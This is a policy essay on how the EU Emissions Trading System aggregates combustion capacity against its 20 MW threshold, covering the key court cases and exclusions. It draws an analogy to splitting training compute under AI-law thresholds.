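# Aggregation Rules in EU Emissions Trading as a Precedent Against Splitting AI Training

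## Thresholds, splitting and the two systems compared

The EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) is the European Union's carbon market. Operators of power stations, factories and other large emitters must hand over one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent amount of another greenhouse gas, that they emit. Plants that burn fuel are covered if their rated thermal input exceeds 20 megawatts (MW). Rated thermal input is the maximum rate at which a boiler, engine or turbine can take in fuel energy, however much it actually burns.

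Suppose one plant has a single 24 MW boiler and another has two 12 MW boilers. Both can burn the same fuel and emit the same amount of carbon dioxide. If the law compared each boiler with the threshold separately, the first plant would need allowances and the second would not.

EU law deals with this by adding the boilers' capacities together first. This is an aggregation rule, which sets which parts count towards one total before anyone compares that total with the threshold. It guards against threshold splitting, which means dividing an activity into parts so that each falls below a limit the whole would exceed. The original *Annex I* (2003) of the directive that set up the system already had the 20 MW limit and, in the text just above it, an instruction to add capacities together.

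Some laws on artificial intelligence (AI) now also use a threshold, attaching duties to models whose training took more than a given number of computing operations. A developer can divide training among several runs, companies or groups of chips, sometimes for ordinary engineering reasons. This raises the same question as with boilers, namely which parts should be added together.

### Why thresholds invite splitting

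Part of the cost of complying with a regulation is fixed. An operator has to draw up a monitoring plan and keep records whether its plant emits five thousand tonnes a year or five hundred thousand. This fixed cost is a heavier burden for small operators, and the benefit of regulating them is usually small. Below some size, the paperwork costs more than the harm it prevents, so lawmakers exempt small operators. Kaplow (2019), in *Optimal regulation with exemptions*, describes such exemptions as one of the most basic features of regulation worldwide and says theorists have largely neglected them.

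*Thresholds and Exceptions as Regulatory Failures* disputes the cost argument, because small firms can often buy compliance as a service, which removes much of the large firm's advantage. It argues that the real reason for thresholds is political, since exempt firms stop opposing a proposed rule and may even welcome one that burdens only their competitors. If so, dropping the threshold would sometimes be the better way to prevent splitting.

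Where a threshold remains, operators can have a financial incentive to split an activity. Let T be the threshold and x the size of the activity. The operator pays nothing if x is at or below T and F + vx if x is above T, where F is the fixed cost of compliance and v is the cost per unit of size. The charge applies to all of x, including the part below T, so the operator's cost jumps at T. If the operator can divide x into parts no larger than T at a cost of S, and the law applies the threshold to each part separately, splitting saves money whenever S is less than F + vx.

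Running at full capacity for a year on natural gas, the 24 MW boiler would use about 757,000 gigajoules of fuel and emit roughly 42,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Reuters' *EU Softens Carbon Market to Ease Pressure on Industry* (2026) put the price of an allowance at €78.58 on 17 July 2026, which would make the annual bill about €3.3 million. Few boilers run that hard, and some operators receive part of their allowances free, so a real bill would usually be lower. Even a quarter of the full bill would pay for a good deal of new pipework or legal advice.

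There is evidence that firms respond in this way, though the best of it here comes from tax. Japan introduced a value-added tax in 1989 with special treatment for small firms. Onji (2009), in *The response of firms to eligibility thresholds*, examined the incentive for a large firm to "masquerade" as many small ones by incorporating its business segments separately. Onji compared the distribution of company sizes before and after the tax, found a cluster of corporations just below the threshold, and attributed it to firms' reactions to the tax. Firms that stopped growing could also produce such a cluster, so the finding depends on how well Onji excluded other explanations.

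No AI law discussed here charges developers by the operation. The burden comes from the duties themselves, so it matters whether firms were avoiding the tax or the cost of complying with it. Suzuki and Kawakubo studied Japanese manufacturers through the introduction and later reforms of the same tax, and found that compliance costs, rather than tax rates, mainly explained how small enterprises adjusted their output. In the terms used above, F can be enough to change firms' behaviour without v. However, their result concerns firms that stayed small, and a developer that can afford a very large training run will feel a fixed cost much less than a small manufacturer does.

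An aggregation rule is also limited to cases where an activity keeps its full size and only its legal description changes. It doesn't affect an operator who buys a 19 MW boiler instead of a 24 MW one, because that plant really is smaller. It also does little to stop an exemption from drawing harmful activity towards firms that really are small, which is the effect that most concerns Kaplow.

### The EU ETS in outline

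The EU ETS began in 2005. *EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)*, a factsheet from ICAP, an international forum of governments with carbon markets, describes it as the oldest cap-and-trade system in force. According to the factsheet, the system covered more than 10,000 installations and airlines up to 2023, which together produced around 38% of the EU's emissions. It has also covered large ships since 2024. The system applies in all 27 EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, and to electricity generation in Northern Ireland, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the current review.

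The European Union's *Directive 2003/87/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) establishes the Emissions Trading System to reduce greenhouse gas emissions at the lowest reasonable cost. The EU caps the number of allowances and lowers the cap each year, currently by 4.3% of a fixed baseline. Operators buy most allowances at auction and may trade them. Firms that can cut emissions cheaply do so and sell their spare allowances to firms for which cuts are more expensive. The European Commission, the EU's executive, says the system helped bring emissions from power and industry about 47% below their 2005 level by 2023.

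Before running a plant, an operator applies to a national authority for a permit. The application describes the plant, the materials it uses, the sources of its emissions and the plan for monitoring them. The authority grants the permit once it is satisfied that the operator can monitor and report emissions. Each year the operator then reports its emissions, an independent verifier checks the figure, and the operator surrenders matching allowances, which cannot be used again. An operator who surrenders too few allowances faces a fine, which the European Commission gives as €40 a tonne in the first trading phase and €100 in the second. The operator must also tell the authority in advance about any extension or significant reduction of capacity that may affect the permit.

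A combustion plant is in the system if its capacity exceeds the threshold, and it must then surrender allowances for its emissions. A 24 MW standby boiler that fires for ten hours a year is therefore included, though it needs very few allowances. A threshold based on actual emissions would move plants in and out of the system as the weather and their orders changed, and nobody could apply it before a plant had run. A boiler's rated capacity is known when it is installed and rarely changes.

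Operators sometimes prefer to stay in the system. Since a 2023 reform, an operator whose installation drops to 20 MW or less because of a change in its production process to cut emissions may keep it in the system until the end of the current five-year period or the next. Free allowances are a likely reason to stay, since a plant that has cut its emissions can sell those it does not use. The savings from being outside the system have also varied a great deal over time. In 2007, the allowance price fell to zero after the authorities had issued too many, so an operator outside the system saved little beyond the paperwork.

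The European Union's directive has other tools besides aggregation for activities below a threshold. One is to lower the threshold, and the directive requires the Commission to report by the end of 2026 on including ships between 400 and 5,000 gross tonnage. Another is to move the duty up the supply chain. A second trading system, ETS2, will cover buildings, road transport and some smaller industry by regulating the firms that put fuel on the market. The carbon cost per unit of fuel will then be much the same for two small boilers as for one large one, because the supplier's duty does not depend on boiler size.

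The law is under revision. The Commission proposed changes on 17 July 2026, and Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026) reported in November on a leaked compromise text. Reuters and Euronews describe disputes over how fast the cap should fall, free allowances and international carbon credits, but not over how boilers are counted toward the threshold.

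### Training compute and the AI thresholds

The AI models at issue are very large sets of numbers, called parameters. Training uses data to adjust the parameters step by step, and every adjustment takes arithmetic. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, define training compute as the total number of operations needed to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single calculation on numbers stored in a form that allows fractions.

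FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast a chip can work. Heim and Koessler give the example of an NVIDIA A100, a chip built for AI work, with a rated speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. In a week at that speed, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would therefore take about 53,000 such chips for a week, or about 1,000 for a year. Real training runs below rated speed, so it needs more chips or more time.

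A training run is one continuous or resumed process that updates a model's parameters. It takes place on a cluster, a set of AI chips networked so they can work on one job. A finished model does not have to correspond to exactly one run or one cluster. A developer may stop a run and resume it weeks later, or put a model through several runs with different data.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", roughly the risk of harm on a large scale, once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. Its provider must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about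 fourfold a year since 2010. At that rate, it would take about twenty months to grow from the EU threshold to the US one.

Regulators chose compute for reasons similar to those for rating boilers. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders, such as companies that rent out chips, can check it. It also tracks cost, so a high threshold exempts small developers. Larger training runs have also tended to produce more capable models, which can do more damage if misused. Heim and Koessler still call compute a crude proxy for risk. They would use it as a first filter to pick out models for closer inspection, then choose safeguards using better evidence, such as tests of what a model can do.

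They also argue that a compute threshold is hard to circumvent, because a developer who uses less compute will generally get a less capable and so less risky model. This argument covers a developer who actually uses less compute, but not one who uses the same total and records it as two amounts. Whether the second developer stays below the threshold depends on which operations the law adds together.

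### How far the comparison goes

Comparing the EU ETS with AI regulation is an argument by analogy. The legislators of 2003 designed the EU ETS with boilers, kilns and furnaces in mind, not computing, and their rules do not govern the interpretation of AI laws. The analogy can provide a worked example of a counting problem and some experience of where the counting goes wrong.

The analogy is also imperfect in ways that affect the counting. Megawatts measure capacity and FLOP measure work done, so the closer counterpart of a boiler's rating is a cluster's speed in FLOP/s. Executive Order 14110 had a separate reporting threshold of that type for computing clusters. A deeper difference is in how splitting affects the harm. Two 12 MW boilers at full load emit the same amount as one 24 MW boiler, but as far as anyone has shown, two models trained with half the compute each are not as capable or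 as dangerous as one model trained with all of it.

### Five questions for any aggregation rule

Whatever the field, a rule that adds parts together has to settle five things.

1. What boundary encloses the parts? Two boilers in one boiler house plainly belong together, and two at opposite ends of a town plainly do not. The hard cases lie between, such as two boiler houses that feed the same steam main. The EU ETS draws its line around the "installation", a term that turns largely on physical connection. For AI the line could go around a run, a model, a cluster or a company.

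2. Who answers for them? Somebody has to hold the permit or send the notification. The EU ETS puts this on the operator, and the AI Act on the provider. Trouble starts when one of the two boilers passes to another company, or when several firms train a model jointly, because the law must then say whether the sum survives and who owes the duties.

3. What quantity goes into the sum? It should be one that rearrangement leaves unchanged. Rated input does well on this score: replace one 24 MW boiler with two of 12 MW and the total is still 24. Total FLOP does well too, provided that someone has a record of every part.

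4. Over what period? Capacity needs none, since a boiler has its rating at every moment. Operations pile up over weeks or months, so a law that counts them has to fix when the count begins and whether a pause, or a new version of the model, sets it back to zero.

5. What stays out of the sum? The EU ETS disregards combustion units under 3 MW, which spares the authorities from counting every small heater but also creates a second threshold inside the first. In AI the main dispute has been over fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model after the large initial run. Heim and Koessler would leave it out, since it usually took only about 1% as much compute as the initial run and many different firms do it, while the AI Act's preamble points towards including it. Their figure dates from 2024. Developers have since put much more compute into the later stages of training, so the same exclusion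 would now remove a larger share of the total.

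## What counts as one installation

The EU ETS adds up capacities only within an installation, so the two 12 MW boilers need a permit only if they belong to the same one. Someone therefore has to decide where the installation ends before adding up the capacities.

Article 3(e) of the directive defines an installation as "a stationary technical unit" where an activity listed in Annex I takes place. The installation also includes any other activity that is directly associated with the listed one, has a technical connection with it and could affect emissions and pollution.

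### The core of the definition

"Stationary" excludes vehicles, and the EU's monitoring rules also exclude emissions from mobile machinery used for transport. At a power station, smoke from the furnace counts, but exhaust from a lorry moving coal around the site doesn't. The directive doesn't define "technical unit", but the European Commission's *Guidelines on how to apply in practice definitions for sites* (2025), which concern a separate law on pollution reporting, give a fair idea of the ordinary meaning. They describe a technical unit as a machine or other equipment fixed in place or connected for use, such as a furnace or an engine. Several units can make up one installation if they work together on a particular function.

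The relevant activity in Annex I is the combustion of fuel in installations whose total rated thermal input exceeds 20 MW, except plants that incinerate hazardous or municipal waste. Any oxidation of fuel counts as combustion, whatever the operator does with the heat, so a factory's drying oven counts just as a power station's boiler does.

The definitions are circular, because a plant is an installation if somebody carries out a listed activity there, but burning fuel is a listed activity only in an installation above 20 MW. This doesn't matter for a single 24 MW boiler, but with two 12 MW boilers the result depends on whether the authority first draws the installation's boundary or applies the threshold. If it first tests each boiler against 20 MW, it will find no listed activity at either and will have nothing to add together. The instruction to add capacities makes sense only if the authority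 first draws the boundary, treating both boilers as parts of one possible installation, and then compares their total capacity with the threshold.

### Site, installation and unit

A unit is a single boiler, engine or turbine. An installation is one or more units together with their associated activities. A site is a piece of land that can hold several installations.

Article 3(e) mentions the site only as the place where the listed activity happens, and the directive does not define how far a site extends. Under the guidelines on pollution reporting, plants form one site if they are in the same location and their activities are related, either through a technical connection or through a common purpose, as with a car assembly plant and the suppliers next door. A road, railway or river between two plants does not automatically make them separate sites, and ownership makes no difference. In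 the European Commission's example of three neighbouring plants, an independent brewery is a site by itself because it has nothing to do with the others, while the other two form a single site although different companies run them.

These distinctions don't matter for most factories. The reporting guidelines also use a broader unit, the "facility", which covers everything one operator runs on a site, and most facilities that reported to the EU's register in 2022 contained exactly one installation. The difficulties arise on large industrial sites where many plants share steam, fuel or cooling.

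### The coal store in EPZ

The main judgment on the extension comes from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose reading of EU law binds national courts. The case is *Elektriciteits Produktiemaatschappij Zuid-Nederland EPZ NV v Bestuur van de Nederlandse Emissieautoriteit* (2016), which lawyers call EPZ after the company that brought it.

EPZ ran a 406 MW coal-fired power station in the Netherlands that used about 2,500 tonnes of coal a day. The coal first lay for six months to a year in a storage yard some 800 metres away, across a public road. A conveyor belt then carried it over the road to the power station, where EPZ ground it to powder and burned it.

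Stored coal reacts slowly with the air, warms up and gives off carbon dioxide. EPZ calculated its emissions from its fuel records, taking the coal it had bought, adjusting for changes in stock, and subtracting any fuel "exported from the installation". It wanted to subtract the coal lost to self-heating as well. Suppose a company buys 900,000 tonnes in a year, ends the year with the same recorded stock, and loses 1% of the coal in the yard. If the loss counts as an export, the company reports burning 891,000 tonnes instead of 900,000 and needs around 22,000 fewer allowances, assuming about 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of coal. The Dutch emissions authority refused the subtraction, EPZ went to court, and the Dutch Council of State asked the CJEU whether the yard was part of the installation.

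The CJEU first considered whether the coal yard could be an installation in its own right. Even if self-heating were a kind of combustion, nothing in the file suggested that it reached 20 MW, so the yard could be included only through the extension to directly associated activities. The power station could not run without coal, and the court held that this was "in itself sufficient" to make storage directly associated with burning it. A technical connection required the storage to be integrated into the same technical process as the combustion, and the court found that the way EPZ had organised the yard, together with the conveyor belt, showed that it was. The 800 metres and the public road between the yard and the power station were "of no relevance". Storage could also clearly affect emissions, since the coal heap gave off carbon dioxide.

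The yard was therefore part of the installation. Coal that oxidised there had never left, so EPZ could not treat it as exported.

If the only test were whether the plant could do without the activity, a power station's installation would include the mine that supplies its coal and the railway that delivers it. The requirement of a technical connection is mainly what keeps the boundary near the plant. The judges treated the conveyor as evidence of both direct association and technical connection, so in practice an authority may learn little by examining the two conditions separately.

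### Dresden and the machines that emit nothing

The absorption chillers at issue in the CJEU's *Energieversorgungscenter Dresden-Wilschdorf GmbH & Co. KG v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2021) emitted no greenhouse gas, unlike a coal heap, which gives off some carbon dioxide. According to the full text in MRF (2021), a Danish law report, the company (EDW) ran gas engines that produced both heat and electricity. Its only customer was a semiconductor factory that was owned by another company, Global Foundries, and was outside the EU ETS. Some of the hot water and steam from EDW's plant went to the chillers, which used the heat to cool water to 5°C or 11°C for the factory.

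The boundary mattered because some free allowances depended on how much heat the installation used. The German authority had granted EDW 78,267 allowances over two decisions, and EDW claimed another 121,013. German law took the boundary of an ETS installation from the plant's ordinary pollution permit, which treated the engines and chillers as one installation because the chillers were noisy. A Berlin court asked the CJEU whether EU law allowed the boundary to be drawn this way.

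Noise was not a sufficient basis for deciding what counts as an installation under the ETS directive, which covers greenhouse gases, whereas the EU's general pollution laws also cover noise, vibration and heat. The German government argued that both define an installation in essentially the same way, so a boundary already drawn under the pollution laws could also be used for the ETS. MRF reports that the judges acknowledged that the ETS directive requires countries to coordinate the two permits, but held that this procedural rule could not change which plants the ETS covers.

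The judges were much more relaxed about what counts as an effect on greenhouse gases. An associated activity need not emit any itself, and nobody has to prove that it has changed emissions, as long as it could. EDW produced part of its heat to supply the chillers, so their demand affected how hard the plant ran and how much it emitted. The judges also thought this reading suited the purpose of the system, because including the chillers in the installation gives the operator a reason to make them more efficient and burn less gas. The chillers could therefore be part of the installation if the other conditions of Article 3(e) were met, which the judges left to the Berlin court to check.

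A chiller that burns no fuel adds nothing to the 20 MW sum, so the ruling widens the installation's boundary without increasing the capacity counted toward the threshold. The case also shows that operators may prefer a wide boundary, since it can bring them more free allowances where those depend on the heat used inside it.

### Applying the definition to hard cases

In both cases the main plant was already in the system, and the dispute was over what else was part of the same installation. With threshold splitting, neither unit is large enough to be regulated alone, so the installation's boundary determines whether there is a regulated plant at all. The same definition applies, but the Court's tests fit less well.

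The Commission's December 2023 guidance on the EU ETS puts those tests in practical terms. An authority can ask whether production would be possible without the activity, and can look for pipes, conveyors or cables between the two. A physical link proves little by itself, since nearly every factory in Europe is connected to the public electricity grid and no one considers them all one installation. Under the Court's test, a link counts if it makes the activity at one end a step in the process at the other.

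Suppose two 12 MW boilers feed steam into one network that supplies a single factory, and either can keep running if the other shuts down. If the test is whether production would be possible without a given boiler, they could count as separate installations, which would be strange for two machines doing the same job through the same pipes. One answer is that the boilers together are the technical unit, since they work jointly to supply the factory's steam. Another is that EPZ made being essential a sufficient condition for direct association, but not a necessary one. The boilers could still be directly associated because they serve one process and each has to burn more when the other stops, which affects its emissions. On either argument, they are very probably one installation of 24 MW.

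The answer becomes less certain as the network grows. Two boiler houses at opposite ends of a town may supply the same district heating system, yet they seem no more like one plant than two power stations on the same grid. The shared network stops being part of one process somewhere between the factory's steam main and the town's heating pipes, but these two examples don't show where.

A company might own two 12 MW boilers on one fenced site, one heating greenhouses and the other supplying a laundry. Because the boilers have no technical connection, they are two installations under Article 3(e). The aggregation rule adds capacities only within an installation, so it does not combine these two. The company needs no permit for either boiler, though it burns as much fuel as the owner of a 24 MW boiler.

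A shared fuel store would complicate this. By the reasoning in EPZ, an oil tank piped to both boilers is directly associated with each of them, but it is much less clear whether the tank also joins the boilers to each other. The case involved one power station and one coal yard, so the question didn't arise. The argument for joining them is that the tank can't sensibly belong to two installations at once. The argument against is that using the same oil doesn't make a greenhouse and a laundry one process.

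The last case is a plant across the road, with its own 12 MW boiler, joined to the first by a pipe. After EPZ, the answer depends on how the pipe is used, not on the road or the distance. If it carries steam that the second plant needs to make its product, the argument for one installation is strong. The argument is weak if the pipe carries spare heat to warm the offices, because production would continue without it. The Dresden factory took hot and cold water from EDW through pipes, and the judges still treated it as a separate plant outside the system. The factory also belonged to a different company, which raises the question of who operates each part. The Court addressed that question in its Granarolo judgment the same year.

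### One site, different permits

Article 3(e) is the same in every country, but national authorities apply it, mostly when they issue permits, and they don't all agree on how much of a site one permit should cover. One country's authority may issue a single permit for a large chemical complex, while another's issues one for each production plant. The same kind of site can therefore count as one installation in one country and several in another.

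Germany's rules for 2013 to 2020 show how such differences arise. An installation included all the parts and process steps it needed to run, plus any ancillary equipment that was physically and operationally connected to it and could contribute to greenhouse gases. If a plant needed a pollution permit, the boundary in that permit was decisive. This saved the authority from drawing a separate ETS boundary for each of these plants, but the same boundary doesn't always suit both purposes. One reason is noise, as EDW's chillers showed. Another is that the legal definitions, which MRF reproduces, differ. The EU's current law on industrial pollution requires an associated activity to be on the same site as the main one, while Article 3(e) of the ETS Directive requires only a technical connection with the activities on that site. A coal yard 800 metres away is therefore easier to include in an ETS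 installation than in a pollution permit, at least on the wording.

Some authorities also issue "framework" permits, under which several operators run parts of one installation. The European Commission asks countries to divide these installations in their pollution reports, so that each operator's share is visible, but does not ask them to divide the permit. It also lets each national authority apply the reporting definitions in light of national circumstances. This discretion is sensible for a pollution register, where a different boundary mostly changes which entry a figure appears under, but with a threshold it can change whether a plant has any duty at all.

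A chemical site might have three production plants, each with its own 9 MW boiler, and enough shared pipework that an authority could reasonably treat it as one installation or three. With the same boilers, fuel and emissions, the site is in the EU ETS if it counts as one 27 MW installation. It is outside the system if it counts as three 9 MW installations, unless the plants carry out some other listed activity.

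On the biggest sites the difference is often smaller, because each plant is over 20 MW by itself. But the boundary still affects small boilers nearby, because once an installation passes the threshold, its permit has to include all its fuel-burning units apart from waste incinerators. A 5 MW boiler needs allowances if it is inside the boundary of a large power station, but may not if it is just outside.

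The Dresden judgment narrows these differences, since a country can no longer rely on its pollution permit where the result conflicts with Article 3(e), but it doesn't remove them. Whether two plants share one technical process is partly an engineering judgement, and two competent authorities can disagree about the same pipework. The CJEU rules only when a national court refers a dispute to it, and an operator that has just learned it needs no permit has little reason to start a dispute.

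A rule that adds up units only within an installation is therefore only as good as the boundary it uses. Physical connection works fairly well as a boundary where units depend on each other, because an operator who separates them loses a useful benefit, such as backup steam while one boiler is under repair. In the terms used earlier, it raises S, the cost of splitting. It gives no protection where the units never needed a connection, as with the greenhouse and the laundry. Adding up everything on a site would catch those two boilers, however the country draws its permits. But it would also combine plants that share only an address, and it would need a definition of a site, which the ETS directive does not have.

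## How the capacities of units are added together

EU law used to combine the capacities of boilers across a whole site. Under the original *Directive 2003/87/EC* (2003), if one operator carried out several activities of the same kind "in the same installation or on the same site", the authority added their capacities together. The greenhouse boiler and the laundry boiler, which are on the same site and have a capacity of 12 MW each, would have counted as 24 MW.

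*Directive 2009/29/EC* (2009) rewrote the annex, keeping only "in the same installation" and dropping the words "one operator". The first change narrowed the sum, because boilers with no technical connection no longer count together. The second widened it to include every unit in the installation, whoever runs it. An operator could escape the 2003 rule by having a second company run one boiler. To escape now, the operator has to do without the technical connection between the boilers, which costs more if they serve the same process. The drawback is that the greenhouse and the laundry, which have no such connection, now escape the sum.

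### The four clauses

In the current text of the law, EUR-Lex's *Directive 2003/87/EC* (2024), clauses 2 to 5 at the start of Annex I govern how capacities are counted.

Clause 2 applies to thresholds that measure production. A ceramics works is in the system if it can fire more than 75 tonnes a day, so a works with two 50-tonne kilns in one installation is included because their capacities add up to 100 tonnes. Clause 3 applies to rated thermal input. Under clause 4, if a unit serves an activity with its own production threshold, that threshold takes precedence over the one for thermal input. A brickworks that can fire 100 tonnes a day is therefore in the system even if its kilns are rated at only 5 MW. Clause 5 specifies what the permit must include once an installation has passed any threshold.

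For an ordinary boiler house only clauses 3 and 5 matter, and the authority can apply them in four steps.

1. List every unit in the installation that burns fuel. Clause 3 mentions boilers, turbines, engines, furnaces and dryers, among others, and even flares.
2. Cross out the units rated under 3 MW. These are the de minimis units, and a unit of exactly 3 MW is not one of them.
3. Add up the ratings of the remaining units. If the total is 20 MW or less, the installation is outside the system, unless it carries out some other listed activity.
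4. If the total is above 20 MW, put the crossed-out units back. The permit has to include every unit that burns fuel, apart from waste incinerators.

The Commission's December 2023 guidance gives the example of an installation with three units of 4 MW, one of 9 MW and eight of 2 MW. The calculation leaves out the eight small units, and the other four add up to 12 + 9 = 21 MW. That is above 20 MW, so the emissions trading system covers the installation. The operator then needs allowances for the emissions of all 37 MW, including the small units.

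There are therefore two sums, one that determines whether the installation is covered and a larger one that determines what it pays for. Adding one small unit can thus make a plant pay for far more than that unit's emissions. Suppose the same plant had started with only two of its 4 MW units. Its actual capacity would have been 33 MW, but it would have counted as 17 MW and stayed out. Buying the third, a 4 MW boiler, would then have brought in the emissions of the whole plant. If the plant burned natural gas and ran at a quarter of its capacity on average, it would emit around 16,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. At the July 2026 allowance price of €78.58, that would cost almost €1.3 million a year before any free allowances.

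### Four small boilers for one large one

Suppose the operator of the 37 MW plant replaces the 9 MW unit with four units of 2.25 MW. All four are under 3 MW, so they are left out of the total. Only the three 4 MW units still count, and the total falls from 21 MW to 12 MW. The plant can burn as much fuel as before, but it is now outside the system.

This is a pure case of threshold splitting, and it works even when the authority has drawn the installation's boundary correctly. The number of units that can be left out is also unlimited. A boiler house with a hundred 2.9 MW boilers has a capacity of 290 MW but counts as zero. Nobody would build one, since it would need a hundred sets of controls and a great deal of maintenance, but replacing one 9 MW boiler with four small ones is plausible. Clauses 2 to 5 don't mention the operator's reasons, so an operator that bought small boilers to stay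 out of the system is treated the same as one that bought them so that it could repair one while the others ran.

The effect of this rule depends on what counts as a unit. Clause 3 lists both burners and kilns as examples, so the text alone could support treating a kiln with many burners as either one unit or many. The Commission's guidance treats the kiln as the unit. The same reasoning should apply to a steel mill's reheating furnace with thirty burners of 0.8 MW each. The furnace would then count as 24 MW, rather than the zero it would count as if each burner were a separate unit and therefore too small to count.

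That closes the gap for equipment in which many small flames heat one chamber, because a single burner does nothing useful outside its furnace. It doesn't close the gap for boilers or engines, because each is a complete machine. A row of small boilers that one controller switches on and off in sequence is somewhere in between. Such a row is arguably a single technical unit, especially as Article 3(e) uses "technical unit" for the installation itself. But if sharing a controller or a steam main were enough to merge boilers, the 3 MW exclusion would hardly ever apply in a normal boiler house. The Commission's own example leaves out eight 2 MW units in the same installation, which suggests that it reads "unit" more narrowly.

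The gap comes from a choice about paperwork, and legislators could have chosen differently. Clause 2 has no minimum size, so ten production lines of 8 tonnes a day count as 80 tonnes a day. Clause 3 could have had no minimum either, but authorities would then have had to look for every water heater in a factory. Or it could have excluded small units only up to a combined limit, say 5 MW per installation. The 37 MW plant would then count as 32 MW both before and after the swap, and the operator would gain nothing from swapping. A rule on training compute that ignored small training runs would have the same weakness as clause 3, and a combined limit would be the obvious fix there too.

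Sometimes the EU has instead changed the quantity that the threshold measures. In the 2009 annex, a plant that made plasterboard or other gypsum products was in the system only if its combustion units exceeded 20 MW. The current annex uses a production capacity of 20 tonnes of gypsum a day. The threshold for carbon black, a fine soot used in tyres, also changed, from 20 MW of combustion to 50 tonnes of product a day. A plant that makes 60 tonnes a day is over either production threshold whether it has one large dryer or ten small ones, so dividing up the burners doesn't keep it out of the system. This only works for industries whose product can be weighed. General-purpose boilers don't have such a product, and it's not clear that AI models do either.

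### Wood-fired units since 2026

The 2009 text also left out units that burned only biomass, such as wood or straw, even if they used some fossil fuel when starting up or shutting down. A 2023 reform removed this exclusion, and under the procedure in force since 1 January 2026, a wood-fired boiler counts like any other boiler.

Suppose an installation has a 15 MW gas boiler and a 10 MW wood boiler. The old rule did not count the wood boiler, so the total was 15 MW and the gas boiler's emissions were not covered either. Under the current rule, the total is 25 MW. The old rule also favoured operators who burned their fuels in separate boilers. A single 25 MW boiler burning a mixture of wood and gas counted in full, while two boilers with the same combined capacity, burning the same fuel, could be left out of the system.

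Biomass still matters, but at a different stage, because clause 1 excludes a whole installation if more than 95% of its average emissions over the relevant five-year period came from biomass that meets the EU's criteria. The old version of the clause excluded an installation only if it burned only biomass.

The 95% test uses emissions, so how the factory runs its boilers also matters. If the wood boiler runs at 80% of capacity all year, it emits about 28,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide on standard emission factors. The gas boiler can then emit a little under 1,500 tonnes before the share from wood falls to 95%, which is roughly 490 hours at full load. The factory could therefore stay out of the trading system if it used the gas boiler only in cold weather, but not if it used it every working day. Because the test compares tonnes of emissions rather than energy, it helps the factory that wood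 emits about twice as much carbon dioxide as gas for the same heat.

### Standby units and capacity limits

Apart from the biomass test, whether an installation is included in the system depends on what its units could burn, regardless of what they actually burn. A hospital might have two 15 MW boilers and run only one at a time, keeping the second for breakdowns. It never burns more than 15 MW of fuel, but it counts as 30 MW because clause 3 adds together the ratings of "all technical units", with no exception for standby equipment. Article 27a supports this reading. It lets countries exclude backup units that run for very few hours, an option that would have little purpose if backup units were already outside the system.

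The argument for counting a standby boiler is that the hospital could run both boilers the next morning, without buying or installing anything, if it grew or the price of heat rose. If an authority left out the spare because the hospital only ever used one boiler, it would have to keep checking that this was still true. However, the rule also brings in plants that hardly emit anything, because they took the precaution of keeping a spare.

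Operators can lower the total capacity by limiting the equipment itself. In *Apollo Tyres* (C-575/20), a Hungarian case decided in June 2022, the Court of Justice accepted in substance that such a limit can reduce the total if it is permanent and the authority can check that it is in place.

On that test, a 24 MW boiler should count as 18 MW if an engineer has fitted a smaller burner that prevents it from taking in more than 18 MW. An instruction in the operating manual not to exceed 18 MW should not lower that figure, because staff could ignore it on a cold day and nobody outside would know. In the hospital's case, the operator might install an interlock, a device that prevents the two boilers from firing together. The operator would have to persuade the authority that nobody could switch the interlock off, which would be difficult because the operator controls it.

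The test seems sensible to me as a general matter of counting, and it carries over to computing better than most of the clauses do. -

### A data centre with twelve generators

A data centre can have a large combustion capacity but low emissions, because its backup generators run mainly during power cuts. Suppose a data centre has twelve diesel generators, each with a rated thermal input of 6 MW. None is under 3 MW, so all of them count, and the total is 72 MW, more than three times the threshold.

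Generator makers usually quote electrical output, which is much lower than fuel input. At an efficiency of 40%, a generator that takes in 6 MW of fuel delivers 2.4 MW of electricity. An operator of such generators that compared the 2.4 MW with the 3 MW limit would wrongly conclude that none of them counted.

If the generators run for the equivalent of 20 hours a year at full load, mostly in tests, they emit about 380 tonnes of carbon dioxide. At €78.58 a tonne, the allowances cost around €30,000. A single 19 MW gas boiler running at full load all year emits more than 33,000 tonnes and needs no allowances.

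The boundary could still change the result. If the data centre has four separate halls, each with three generators and its own fuel and wiring, an authority might treat it as four installations of 18 MW, all outside the system. If the twelve generators feed common switchgear, so that any generator can supply any hall, the case for one installation of 72 MW is much stronger.

Assuming the data centre is one installation, a country has two options for exclusion under Article 27a. It may exclude an installation that reported emissions of less than 2,500 tonnes, not counting biomass, in each of the previous three years. It may also exclude reserve or backup units that ran for no more than 300 hours a year over the same three years. The data centre easily meets both conditions.

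However, twelve generators at full load emit about 19 tonnes an hour, so they would reach the 2,500-tonne limit after 130 hours and emit over 5,700 tonnes in 300 hours. The backup exclusion applies "under the same conditions" as the other exclusion, which include returning to the system after a year of 2,500 tonnes or more. Under a literal reading, a long power cut could therefore end the exclusion well before the generators had run for 300 hours. A more generous reading would apply only the hours limit to backup units, since that limit would otherwise have little effect for a large set of generators.

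It is also unclear how excluding a backup unit affects the rest of an installation. If a country excludes the hospital's spare boiler, the main boiler is only 15 MW, but clause 3 still adds up all the units that are part of the installation. On the stricter reading, the spare still counts toward the total, so the main boiler stays in the system and the hospital saves only the allowances for the few hours when the spare runs.

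A new data centre has a further problem because it has no three-year record. As the rules are worded, it starts inside the system and has to wait to leave until its country next sends the Commission a list of installations, which happens every five years.

### When the obligation begins

The sum can show that an installation belongs in the system, but not when its operator starts to owe allowances, because a plant has its full rating before it has burned any fuel. In *Vattenfall Europe Generation v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2016), a dispute about a new German power station, the Court of Justice held that the obligation starts with the first emission of greenhouse gases, which may come before the plant has generated any electricity. New power stations burn fuel during months of trial runs before they supply electricity in the normal way.

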